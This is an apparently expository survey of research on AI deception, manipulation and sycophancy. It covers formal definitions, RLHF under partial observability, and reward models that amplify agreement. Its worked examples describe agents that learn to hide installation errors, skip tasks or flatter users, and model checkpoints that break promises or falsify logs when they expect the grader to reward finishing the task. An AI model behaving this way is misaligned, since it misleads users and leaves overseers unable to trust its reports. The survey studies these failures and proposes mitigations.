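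Deception is traditionally defined as intentionally causing a false belief. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues turned this definition into a purely behavioral test using causal games, which are diagrams of how each player's choices affect the others' choices and payoffs. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the test. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing a policy, so it would be willing to switch to another policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. Agent S deceives agent T about a statement when S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the statement, and S does not believe it.

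Their example is a war game. A defender has a 90% chance of being strong and is otherwise weak, and an attacker wants to attack only a weak one. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for doing what suits its type (holding its ground if strong, retreating if weak). A weak defender that retreats reveals its weakness, gets attacked and earns 1. If it holds its ground, it passes for strong, avoids the attack and earns 2. If the attacker were certain to stay away, the weak defender would retreat and earn 3. It therefore holds its ground to prevent the attack, which makes the bluff intentional.

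A legible reach isn't deception under this test, because the observer's belief is true, even though the robot bends its path entirely for the observer's sake. The decoy reach in the bottle game is deception, assuming the robot would otherwise take the easier direct path. Whether the flattering answer is deceptive depends on what the chatbot would have done if the flaw had been obvious to it. If it would have pointed out the flaw, it believed its answer and made an honest mistake. If it would have praised the plan anyway, it doesn't count as believing the praise, and the answer is deceptive as long as the chatbot gives it for the sake of the user's reaction.

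By the same reasoning, the 2017 robot hand plausibly deceived its evaluators even though it had no information that they existed. It hovered because they approved of hovering, and it would have done so whether or not it held the object. This reasoning assumes that a policy that adapts only through training counts as an agent with intentions, which is doubtful.

A transcript can't settle such questions. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program whose output depends on two coin tosses. One determines whether it announces an insider trade, and the other whether it announces that it will admit the trade to the user. A quarter of its outputs describe a trade and a cover-up, although the program doesn't select the cover-up for its effect on anybody. Shkolnikov proposes checking whether a system's preference for a falsehood is stronger when the falsehood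 brings an advantage. For flattery, one could compare a chatbot's ratings of the same plan when the user presents it as their own and as a stranger's. In experiments on two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found some deceptive-looking behavior without the supposed mechanism behind it, but also direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a misleading answer.

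Shkolnikov contrasts this with the behavioral definition of Park and colleagues, who define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of an outcome other than the truth. Their definition doesn't require intention, and it covers sycophancy. This broader definition is more practical for judging a reward, because a model rewarded for causing false beliefs will tend to cause them, whatever goes on inside it.

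### Four marks of manipulation

Manipulation is broader than deception in most accounts, because a person can manipulate others with true statements, for example by telling a nervous traveler about recent plane crashes. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) reviews earlier definitions and finds four recurring features. A system has an incentive if changing the person raises its reward in training, and it has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior serves some objective. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Harm means the person ends up worse off than they would have been otherwise.

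| | Legible reach | Decoy reach | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intent | Yes, the planner computes the observer's belief | Yes, in the same way | Uncertain, may be a trained habit |
| Covertness | Some, if people don't know why the path bends | High | High |
| Harm | Usually none | A lost round in a game | Possibly serious, if the user invests |

Incentive and intent are as present in the legible reach as in the decoy, and intent is harder to establish for the flattering answer, which could do the most damage. Incentive and intent therefore show that a system is influencing people, but not whether the influence is objectionable. Requiring intent would also exclude many cases of manipulation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) makes this point about accounts of manipulation as trickery, which fit badly when manipulation emerges from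 a system without anyone intending it.

Harm separates the cases better, but someone has to decide what counts as harm and what baseline to measure it against. Carroll and colleagues point out that people's beliefs and preferences also change without any AI system, often for the better, so their initial state is a poor baseline. People also disagree about whether losing a round of a game counts as harm. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) treats deception as harmful whatever its consequences, because it circumvents rational decision-making. That seems too strict for games in which players expect feints.

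*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) defines both terms by their effect on people, without reference to the system's mind. A statement is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to think. It is manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions. These definitions give the expected result for both reaches. The flattering answer counts as deceptive if the user, once shown the flaw, would no longer call the plan excellent. Honest mistakes that mislead people also count as deceptive. Tarsney accepts stricter standards for AI than for people, partly because AI can produce misleading content on a far larger scale. But a developer trying to fix a chatbot still needs to know whether it misleads users because it lacks knowledge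 or because it is trying to please them.

### In defense of shaping beliefs

Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reply that a program that chooses the order of math exercises is supposed to change what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't. Students can also ask for this influence. Cooperative robots, too, can help people by intentionally influencing their beliefs. In the studies of legible motion, people learned more from a moderately exaggerated path than from the direct one.

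Similar cases occur in speech. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Defining Deception in Decision Making* that nobody can tell the whole truth, and that a technically false statement can bring a listener closer to it. Suppose a drive takes 40 minutes, and a listener always subtracts a third from other people's estimates. If a friend tells the listener that the drive takes an hour, the listener will believe the correct figure.

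This argument can justify too much, though, such as exaggerating the health benefits of exercise to people who underrate them. Tarsney rejects such benevolent deception by AI, because it would mean optimizing systems to promote the beliefs and values of their developers or regulators.

One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the behavior would still work if the observer knew exactly what the agent was doing. A legible reach would, and it might work even better, since people may accept odd motion more readily when they know a robot is signaling. A decoy would fail, as it began to after a few rounds in the study. Praise would mean little to a user who knew that the agent praised every plan.

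But openness isn't enough. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the example of guilt trips, which can manipulate people who see exactly what is going on. Carroll and colleagues therefore count influence as persuasion if the person is aware of it and also meaningfully assents. Shaping someone's beliefs is then acceptable when the belief is true and the person would agree to the method if they knew about it. In a game, the players' agreement to the rules can replace the requirement of truth, although the drop in trust among the bottle players suggests that the deception may also have effects outside the game.

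### Whether a reward can include these conditions

A robot arm's reward can easily depend on whether the observer's belief is true, because the arm's target is specified in the planner. Dragan and colleagues note that a robot able to plan deceptive motion can also measure how misleading its ordinary motion is. It could then avoid, for example, detouring around an obstacle in a way that looks like a reach for something else. Rewarding true beliefs about a business plan or a mathematical proof is harder, because someone has to know whether the answer is right, and raters often don't.

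Removing an agent's incentive to influence people also removes its incentive to influence them honestly. Sahbane and colleagues tested a method that trains an agent as though its actions couldn't affect the other player's decision. In the war game, the agent became honest. In another game, it could score only by influencing the other player's guess about a hidden number, whether honestly or not, and it learned nothing. A second method, called shielding, checks each new policy for deception and keeps the last safe policy if the new one fails. It led to the best honest policy in both games. These were toy games, however, in which the program could check every possible situation and the other player never changed strategy.

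Abdulhai and colleagues include deception in the reward by measuring the listener's regret, which is how much worse off the listener is after the conversation than if they had acted on their earlier beliefs. The loss can be in results, in the accuracy of their beliefs, or in both. Fifty people rated how deceptive a speaker was in three kinds of conversation. The combined measure correlated with their ratings at 0.70 for selling a house, 0.37 for nutrition advice and 0.48 for small talk between colleagues. GPT-4's judgments correlated with the ratings at only 0.16 to 0.19.

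This measure compares the conversation with silence, so it misses some flattery. If the user already believed the flawed plan was excellent, and the chatbot's praise changes neither their confidence nor their actions, the regret is zero. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing chatbots, instead checks whether correcting the misstatement would plausibly change what the user understands or decides, and it counts unjustified agreement as deception. A reward based on this test would penalize the flattery, but only if the auditor knows the right correction.

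Whether a person assents to being influenced is even harder to establish. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want a system to influence them, and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. The first answer at least comes from someone the system hasn't yet changed. But the influence itself could produce the later approval, so an agent rewarded for that approval could again score well by changing what the person believes.

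## What agents learn when human judges see only part of their work

A chatbot that searches the web reads pages its user never sees, and a coding agent may run hundreds of commands before it reports back. The user still rates the result, and the developer may train the agent on that rating. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze what RLHF teaches an agent under these conditions. They assume an unusually good judge, who has stable values, makes only random errors when comparing two options, and supplies as many comparisons as the algorithm needs. The problems they find arise because this judge sees only part of what the agent did.

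### From the judge's guesses to the reward

In their model, the agent passes through a series of states, and each state has some value for the judge. The true return of the whole history is the sum of these values. The agent sees every state, but the judge sees only an observation of each, such as a line in a log. Several histories can leave the same log, so the judge has to guess which one occurred. B(history | log) is the probability that the judge gives a history after reading a log. The log's apparent return is the average true return under these probabilities:

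apparent return of a log = sum over all histories of B(history | log) · true return of the history

Given two logs, the judge chooses between them by the usual preference formula of RLHF, applied to apparent returns instead of true ones.

The standard algorithm ignores that difference and treats the judge as having seen both histories in full. It inverts the formula to infer scores from the judge's choices. Unlimited comparisons would determine every score up to a constant that doesn't affect the agent, but those scores are apparent returns. Policy training then looks for the policy with the highest average apparent return.

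Collecting more comparisons therefore doesn't help. In an online discussion of *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang agreed with a reader that the problem would remain even if the developers knew the apparent return of every log. The problem also affects direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model, because the comparisons still reflect what the judge believed.

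### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A history's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which the apparent return falls short, or zero if it doesn't. A policy's errors are the averages over the histories it produces. Lang and colleagues use them to define two failures, which they measure against the policy with the highest true return:

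- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher overestimation error than the best policy, and a higher apparent return.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower underestimation error than the best policy, and a lower true return.

The first definition follows Park and colleagues' behavioral account of deception, and it covers the robot hand that hovered in front of the ball.

The second term comes from psychology, where the overjustification effect means that people come to depend on an outside reward to keep working at a task. Giving an observer better information can count as a failure when it takes time from more useful work. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets their advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on next steps. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the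 advisor learns more about it, but most of the meeting is wasted.

Their main theorem compares a policy that maximizes apparent return but not true return with one that maximizes true return but not apparent return. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and deterministic observations, so a given state always looks the same to the judge, although different states may look alike. With random observations, the algorithm would average the judge's choices over several possible logs, and the scores it inferred would no longer match the apparent returns exactly.

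The proof rests on one equation:

apparent return − true return = overestimation error − underestimation error

For every history, the apparent return minus the true return equals the judge's overestimation error minus the underestimation error, because at most one of the two errors is above zero. The same is therefore true of a policy's averages. Suppose the best policy has a true return of 10 and an apparent return of 8, while its rival has a true return of 7 and an apparent return of 9. The apparent return minus the true return is −2 for the best policy and +2 for the rival. On average, the judge must therefore overestimate the rival more than the best policy, underestimate it less, or both.

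Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality. A worse policy can look optimal only if the judge's error favors it over the better policy by at least the difference in their true returns. In the example, the rival's true return is 3 points lower, but the judge's error favors it by 4 points.

The theorem is hard to dispute because it requires little more than subtraction, but it doesn't estimate how much true return the agent gives up. It concerns changes in the judge's errors, not their size. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the judge overestimates even the best policy, and others in which a poor policy is better than it looks. So an agent looking better than it is doesn't prove that training passed over a better policy. The model also leaves out what happens after the interaction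 ends. *RLHS* (2025), which proposes feedback in hindsight, addresses a different error, in which people mispredict how an interaction will affect them later.

The theorem also describes perfect optimization, but real training stops earlier. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) offers some evidence on what further training does. The researchers took an early and a late checkpoint from a model's reinforcement learning and tested each under two opposite beliefs, that a grader rewards honesty or that it rewards finishing the task. The early checkpoint broke an explicit promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The late checkpoint broke the promise only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and its behavior differed far more between the two conditions.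 A second task, in which the model could falsify a log, showed the same pattern. These tests varied what the grader rewarded but not what it could see, so they support only part of the argument, that longer training can make a model's honesty depend more on the reward it expects.

### Hiding an error message

In Lang and colleagues' first example, an agent installs software on a user's computer. It first installs drivers for a graphics card, which are worth 1 to the user. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, which lets programs run calculations on the card. Success is worth 10 and failure is worth −5. The agent can run the CUDA installer normally, so that the log shows success or failure, or add a short instruction that discards error messages. With that instruction, the log still shows a success but not a failure. The user dislikes a hidden failure more than an open one, by a penalty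 r.

If the log shows the drivers but nothing about CUDA, the agent either stopped after installing the drivers or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. The judge's suspicion is the probability they assign to a hidden failure. The table shows the returns for r = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Chance that CUDA installs | After the drivers, the agent | True return | Apparent return, suspicion 0.5 | Apparent return, suspicion 0.9 |
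|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | tries CUDA and logs errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | tries CUDA and hides errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When CUDA has a 50% chance of installing, the agent should try to install it and log any errors. But a judge with a suspicion of 0.5 overestimates the return of the hiding policy by 1.5 points on average, so that policy looks like the best of the three. RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide its errors, which is deceptive inflation, and the user loses half a point of true return.

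At a suspicion of 0.9, the open attempt looks better. An open failure lowers the apparent return by 5. A missing CUDA message lowers it by suspicion × (5 + r), because the judge blames the agent only as far as they suspect it. Hiding therefore pays as long as

suspicion < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the limit is 5/6, so the agent does better by being open only if the judge is more than 83% sure that a missing message hides a failure. If the user minds hidden failures more, less suspicion is enough, and at r = 5 the limit is one half. The chance of success doesn't affect the limit, because the two options differ only when the installation fails. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents with many combinations of suspicion and penalty, the agents' behavior switched exactly where the formula predicted.

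### When suspicion makes things worse

The lower half of the table shows that telling judges to assume the worst can reduce the agent's true return. With a 10% chance of success, CUDA isn't worth trying and the agent should stop after the drivers. A judge with a suspicion of 0.9 often mistakes this sensible decision for a hidden failure and underestimates it by 5.4 points, so the agent learns to attempt the installation openly. In this case of overjustification, the agent gives up 3.5 points of true return to show the judge that it hasn't hidden a failure.

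Less suspicion doesn't help here either, because hiding errors always looks better to the judges than stopping. An agent that stops always leaves the ambiguous log. One that tries to install CUDA and hides its errors leaves the same log when it fails, but the log shows success when the installation works. As long as CUDA has some chance of installing, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the best policy.

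The second example reverses the ambiguity. An agent installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installer logs only errors, so a successful installation leaves no message. A verbose setting also logs successes, but it fills the log with output the user would rather not read. If the log shows only the Python installation, the judge must decide whether NumPy installed quietly or the agent skipped it. The judge's trust is the probability they assign to NumPy having installed quietly.

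Relative to having only Python, the paper's formulas imply that a quiet success is worth 5, a failure costs 1, and a success with verbose output is worth 5 − r. With r = 1 and a 50% chance of success, the returns are:

| After Python, the agent | True return | Apparent return, trust 0.9 | Apparent return, trust 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| skips NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| installs it quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
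| installs it with verbose output | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With a trusting judge, the agent learns to skip the installation, because it gets credit anyway and avoids the risk of a visible failure. With a suspicious judge, it learns to produce the long log that the user doesn't want. The agent switches between the two at a trust of 0.3, where they look equally good. The quiet installation, which is truly best, never scores highest, because skipping always leaves the same log as a quiet success. In the simulations, the agents behaved as the theory predicted except in four cases, where they chose verbose output instead of skipping.

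This example also shows a weakness in the definitions. At a trust of 0.9, skipping NumPy counts as both deceptive inflation and overjustification. The judge slightly undervalues quiet successes, and an agent that skips the installation has no quiet successes to undervalue, so its underestimation error is lower. Yet the agent has revealed nothing and made no effort to justify itself. A policy that meets the definition of overjustification may therefore have little in common with the student who over-explains.

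Judges also cannot always solve the problem by answering comparisons strategically. Lang and colleagues prove this with a small case, which can be illustrated with two repairs. The thorough repair is better than the superficial one and looks the same, except that it occasionally produces a visible fault. No set of answers makes the thorough repair the agent's best choice. If the judge prefers repairs without visible faults, the agent learns the superficial repair, which never shows one, but if the judge prefers visible faults, the agent learns to cause them.

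### A judge who knows the policy

In both examples, the judge's suspicion stays the same whatever the agent does. A judge who knew the agent's policy exactly could adjust that suspicion to match. Suppose the agent stops after installing the drivers in half of its runs. In the other half, it tries to install CUDA, which has a 50% chance of working, and hides any errors. In 100 runs, it stops 50 times, succeeds 25 times and hides a failure 25 times. The log has no CUDA message in 75 of these runs, and an informed judge knows that a third of those 75 are hidden failures.

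With r = 1, the true return is 1 when the agent stops and −5 when it hides a failure. The judge therefore values the ambiguous log at −1, the average over the 75 runs. This is 2 points too low for each of the 50 runs in which the agent stopped and 4 points too high for each of the 25 hidden failures. These errors cancel out, so the judge gets the policy's average return over these runs right even though it misjudges every one of them. If the agent always tried CUDA and hid its errors, the judge would read every missing message as a failure, and hiding would gain the agent nothing.

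Lang and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the judge knows the policy and how the environment works, and updates their beliefs perfectly, the policy's apparent return equals its true return. Such a judge could calculate how well the policy does on average without seeing anything.

The researchers acknowledge that these conditions are unrealistic. Training keeps changing the policy, and developers collect ratings because they don't know how good it is. People can learn some of an agent's habits. For example, viewers came to distrust a robot's decoy reaches after a few rounds. But comparisons collected before the agent changed still reflect the judge's earlier expectations.

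In a study with people, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) found that judges' beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly changed which behavior they preferred, and that simple interventions could shift those beliefs. Their paper, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, also derives a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short, which depends on the mismatch between the judge's beliefs and an ideal set. In their simulations, it was often a mistake for judges to assume that the agent would act optimally. Developers might therefore get better feedback by telling judges what an agent can do, though this is much less information than the exact policy that the proof requires.

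### Building the judge's beliefs into training

Developers can instead accept that the judge will be wrong and have the algorithm correct for it. If they know the judge's beliefs, B, the algorithm can look for true returns that would explain the judge's choices given those beliefs.

In the NumPy example, suppose the judge's trust is 0.9, meaning they are 90% sure that a log without a NumPy message reflects a quiet success. Their choices imply that they value this log at 4.5 points more than Python alone. Standard RLHF would give 4.5 points to both a quiet success and skipping NumPy. A belief-aware algorithm corrects this by accounting for the judge's uncertainty. If skipping NumPy adds nothing, a quiet success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 points, which is the correct value.

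To tell the two histories apart, the algorithm also has to work out that skipping adds no value, which it can do from unambiguous logs. It can learn how much a failure lowers the value by comparing a failed NumPy installation without Python to doing nothing. Adding that amount back to the value of Python followed by a visible failure gives the value of Python alone. This calculation assumes that each state has its own value and that these values add up.

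Lang and colleagues tested the method on four versions of their examples, again with r = 1:

| Task and chance of success | Judge's belief | Standard RLHF | Belief-aware RLHF | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | Suspicion 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors | Logs errors |
| CUDA, 10% | Suspicion 0.9 | Tries CUDA openly | Stops after drivers | Stops after drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | Trust 0.9 | Skips NumPy | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
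| NumPy, 50% | Trust 0.1 | Uses verbose output | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

Belief-aware training found the best policy in three of the four cases, and standard RLHF found it in none. However, the judge was a program, and the algorithm received the judge's exact beliefs and choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of histories. Ten training runs gave the same policy each time. The test shows that the correction can work when developers know precisely how the judge is mistaken, but nobody knows that about a real person.

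### What the comparisons can't settle

In the first row, the agent learned to hide its errors even though the algorithm had a perfect model of the judge's beliefs. This happened because the CUDA example has a second ambiguity. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent arranged to discard error messages, so the judge's choices reveal only the average value of these two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each one is.

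Suppose the judge considers an open success and a success with errors switched off equally likely. Both are actually worth 10, so the average is 10. But the average would also be 10 if an open success were worth 5 and a success with errors switched off were worth 15. The judge would make the same choices under either set of values, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. With a 50% chance of success, the second set gives the open attempt a return of 1 and the hiding policy a return of 5.5. An algorithm that settled on the second set would train the agent to hide its errors, though the judge never wanted that.

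If a change to the true returns averages to zero for every log under the judge's beliefs, the judge would make the same choices with or without it. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity, counting only those that could come from values attached to individual states. The ambiguity is zero in the NumPy example but not in the CUDA example. The researchers attribute the success in the table's second row to luck, since the algorithm happened to settle on harmless values.

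They also construct a case in which some of the values that fit the judge's choices lead to a worse policy than standard RLHF would. So a correct belief model doesn't guarantee an improvement. The algorithm also needs a way to choose among these values, or to act cautiously when they conflict, and the researchers leave this to future work.

Even without ambiguity, developers would know a judge's beliefs only approximately. Lang and colleagues prove that small enough errors in the belief model then cause only small errors in the inferred returns, but the amount of error that is tolerable varies. If the judge's trust in the NumPy example is 0.9 and the developers assume 1, the algorithm estimates the return of a quiet success as 4.5 instead of 5, and the agent still installs NumPy quietly. If the trust is 0.1 and they assume 0.2, the estimate falls to 2.5, which is less than the 4 points for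 a success with verbose output, so the agent goes back to producing the long log. The same error of 0.1 has a larger effect in the second case because the judge's choices carry much less information about quiet successes when the judge thinks they are unlikely.

### Beliefs about features

The method requires a probability for every complete history, which is a larger practical obstacle. A real user of a coding agent has no opinion about most of the states a computer passes through. Li and colleagues object that belief models need hand-specified belief states, and that these don't carry over to open-ended tasks in which agents act and communicate freely.

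*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, proposes a simpler correction: adjusting the standard preference formula for what annotators know and how well they judge. Lang and Forré still model the judge's beliefs, but, as in their definition of apparent return, only about the features the judge cares about, such as whether a program works and whether it is secure. The developers then need to know how strongly the judge believes each feature is present, and the algorithm infers how much the judge values each one.

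Ambiguity can still arise. Lang and Forré give the example of code with vulnerabilities that the evaluator doesn't detect. Suppose working code is worth 10 points to the evaluator and a vulnerability subtracts 8. An evaluator who never notices vulnerabilities values all working code at 10 and would make the same choices if a vulnerability subtracted nothing or 100, so the algorithm can't learn that security matters.

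The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator recognizes a vulnerability in some of the examples. The algorithm can then infer the penalty of 8 from their lower rating of that code, and apply it to code where the evaluator missed the problem. More generally, the algorithm can infer the value of each feature from the judge's choices only if the judge's beliefs about the features vary enough, and independently enough. Easy cases are therefore useful for training on hard ones, because a judge who spots simple flaws shows how much such flaws matter. But something other than the judge must still detect the flaws in the hard cases.

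Lang and Forré introduce models that "cover" the judge's belief model, so an exact model is not needed. A covering model may contain features the judge does not use, as long as it can represent any values and beliefs the judge might have. If the feedback leaves no ambiguity in the covering model, the algorithm still infers the correct returns. But each additional feature adds a value that the algorithm must infer from the judge's choices, so the feedback has to be more varied.

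Large pretrained models might supply these features, since they already represent a great deal about code, text and what people believe. Lang and Forré outline how developers could use one such model to represent both what the judge believes and what the agent did. That would answer Li and colleagues' objection about specifying beliefs by hand. The proposal is preliminary, and they ran no experiments.

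It also depends on the model distinguishing what it knows from what the evaluator knows. Suppose the evaluator overlooks a vulnerability and values the code at 10, but the model detects the vulnerability and assumes the evaluator did too. The algorithm would infer that the evaluator saw the vulnerability and didn't mind it. The better the model is at finding flaws that people miss, the more often it could make this mistake, unless it is equally good at predicting what they miss.

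## How preference ratings turn agreement into sycophancy

People who rate a chatbot's reply can usually read all of it, but they may still prefer it just because it agrees with them. If enough raters do this, training on their ratings produces sycophancy, where the chatbot endorses or flatters a user's view even when that view is false or unwise.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants. Researchers still use their tests, in which the user suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or questions the chatbot's answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). Sharma and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the comparisons that people make for RLHF. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness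 and other qualities. But this correlation doesn't explain why training should make a model agree more often.

### From raters' choices to a reward for agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the missing steps. It considers prompts that convey a false belief. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can. Each possible response either agrees with the user (A = 1) or corrects them (A = 0).

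Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can teach the reward model how much agreement is worth. The researchers therefore measure the raters' bias on these mixed pairs, as the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins:

B = average of log( P(agreeing answer preferred) / P(correcting answer preferred) )

With unlimited comparisons that fit the usual RLHF preference formula, B equals the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. Agreement gets one extra unit of reward if raters choose it 73% of the time in every such pair, and 0.2 units if they choose it 55% of the time. If the choices fit the formula only roughly, agreement is still guaranteed to get more reward when B is large enough.

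B can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. A few agreeing answers that lose almost every time have very large negative log-odds, which can outweigh many narrow wins.

The bias also depends on the prompt, because raters who like to see users affirmed may favor agreement whichever side of an argument the user takes. A dataset that covers both sides equally can therefore still train the reward model to favor agreement.

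Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for such a bias. Raters may find an agreeing answer more supportive even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the mistake and think the answer is correct. Shared mistakes should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The researchers therefore conjecture that having someone else rate the answers would make models less sycophantic, but they didn't test this.

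### How training amplifies the gap

In policy training, a number β, the optimization strength, sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty for moving away from the base model, which here means the model as it was before this step. In the ideal case, training multiplies the base model's probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Shapira and colleagues show that the frequency of agreement then changes by

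change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the base model's responses to the prompt, and Z is the average of e^(βr) over the same responses. Agreement becomes more common exactly when it goes along with a high value of e^(βr). Since A is either 0 or 1, the condition for amplification is

average of e^(βr) over agreeing responses > average of e^(βr) over correcting responses

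At low optimization strength, this comes down to whether agreeing responses have the higher average reward.

Suppose the base model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and agreement earns a reward of 1 while correction earns 0. At β = 1, agreement has a weight of 0.3 × e ≈ 0.82 and correction has a weight of 0.7, so agreement rises to 0.82 / 1.52, or about 54%. The table adds one case with a weaker bias among raters and another with a base model that rarely agrees.

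| Optimization strength β | Starts at 30%, reward gap 1 | Starts at 30%, reward gap 0.2 | Starts at 1%, reward gap 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 54% | 34% | 3% |
| 2 | 76% | 39% | 7% |
| 5 | 98% | 54% | 60% |

Only the product of the gap and the strength matters here, so raters who prefer agreement just 55% of the time can cause as much sycophancy as those who prefer it 73% of the time if the training is five times as strong. Shapira and colleagues point out that a base model that is confident of the facts has almost no sycophancy for training to amplify. The last column shows this at low strengths, but strong enough training makes even a confident model sycophantic unless the base model never agrees.

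Average rewards can mislead when optimization pressure, β, is high. Suppose every correction earns 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the tenth is flattering enough to earn 3. Correction then has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.3. If 30% of answers agree before training, that share falls to 26% at β = 0.5, but is 31% at β = 1 and 71% at β = 2. As β rises, the exponential weight increasingly favors the highest-scoring answers, which here are the flattering ones. Someone who checked only the average reward, or stopped the experiment at low β, would expect training to reduce sycophancy.

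### A penalty, and the detector it needs

The paper also derives the smallest correction that keeps agreement with false beliefs from rising above the base model's level. Developers would subtract an amount λ from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief:

λ = (1/β) · log( average of e^(βr) over agreeing responses / average of e^(βr) over correcting responses )

If this is negative, no penalty is needed. In the example with a reward gap of 1, the two averages are e^β and 1, so λ is 1 at every strength. The penalty cancels the extra unit of reward, so agreement stays at 30%.

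This policy stays closest to the result of ordinary training among all those that satisfy the condition. It changes how often the model agrees, but training can still make better-written answers more likely, both among those that agree and among those that correct the user. It also leaves in place the 30% of sycophantic answers that the base model already gave.

To apply the penalty, developers have to know which prompts contain a false belief and which responses endorse it. Penalizing all agreement would also punish the model for correctly telling users they are right. Shapira and colleagues say the main challenge is reliability under optimization, because people often imply a view through framing, which makes soft endorsement hard to distinguish from neutrality.

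Suppose we change the example so that the base model agrees openly in 20% of its answers and by implication in another 10%. Both kinds of agreement earn the extra unit, but the detector recognizes only the open kind. With a penalty of 1 and β = 2, open agreement falls to 12%, while implied agreement grows to 45%. Total agreement rises from 30% to 57%, even though the detector's results show an improvement.

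### How often rewards favor agreement

To measure how often reward models give higher scores to agreement than to accuracy, the researchers took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored all 128 with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the answers generated to support the user had the higher average reward.

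They next tested whether the tilt predicts behavior. A different model wrote N answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. This method, called best-of-N, applies more optimization pressure as N grows. In the worked example, every agreeing answer outscores every correction, so the selected answer corrects the user only if all N do. Agreement would rise from 30% with one answer to 51% with two and 76% with four.

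As predicted, sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. The model was also more sycophantic across all the prompts after reinforcement learning than before it.

This supports the theory's account of direction, but the 30 to 40% is a rough figure. The reward models had between about 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones. The two instructions may also have produced different styles, so some of the gap could come from the reward models scoring an encouraging tone higher. And not every prompt contained a false belief. In one example, the user asks for the chatbot's favorite color and guesses blue.

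### What raters prefer in real datasets

Human raters' general preference for agreement is weaker than is usually assumed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between answers. An AI grader placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

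| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers acting as users) | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Much of the raters' preference for agreement involves valid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. They add that a dataset full of valid claims could still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

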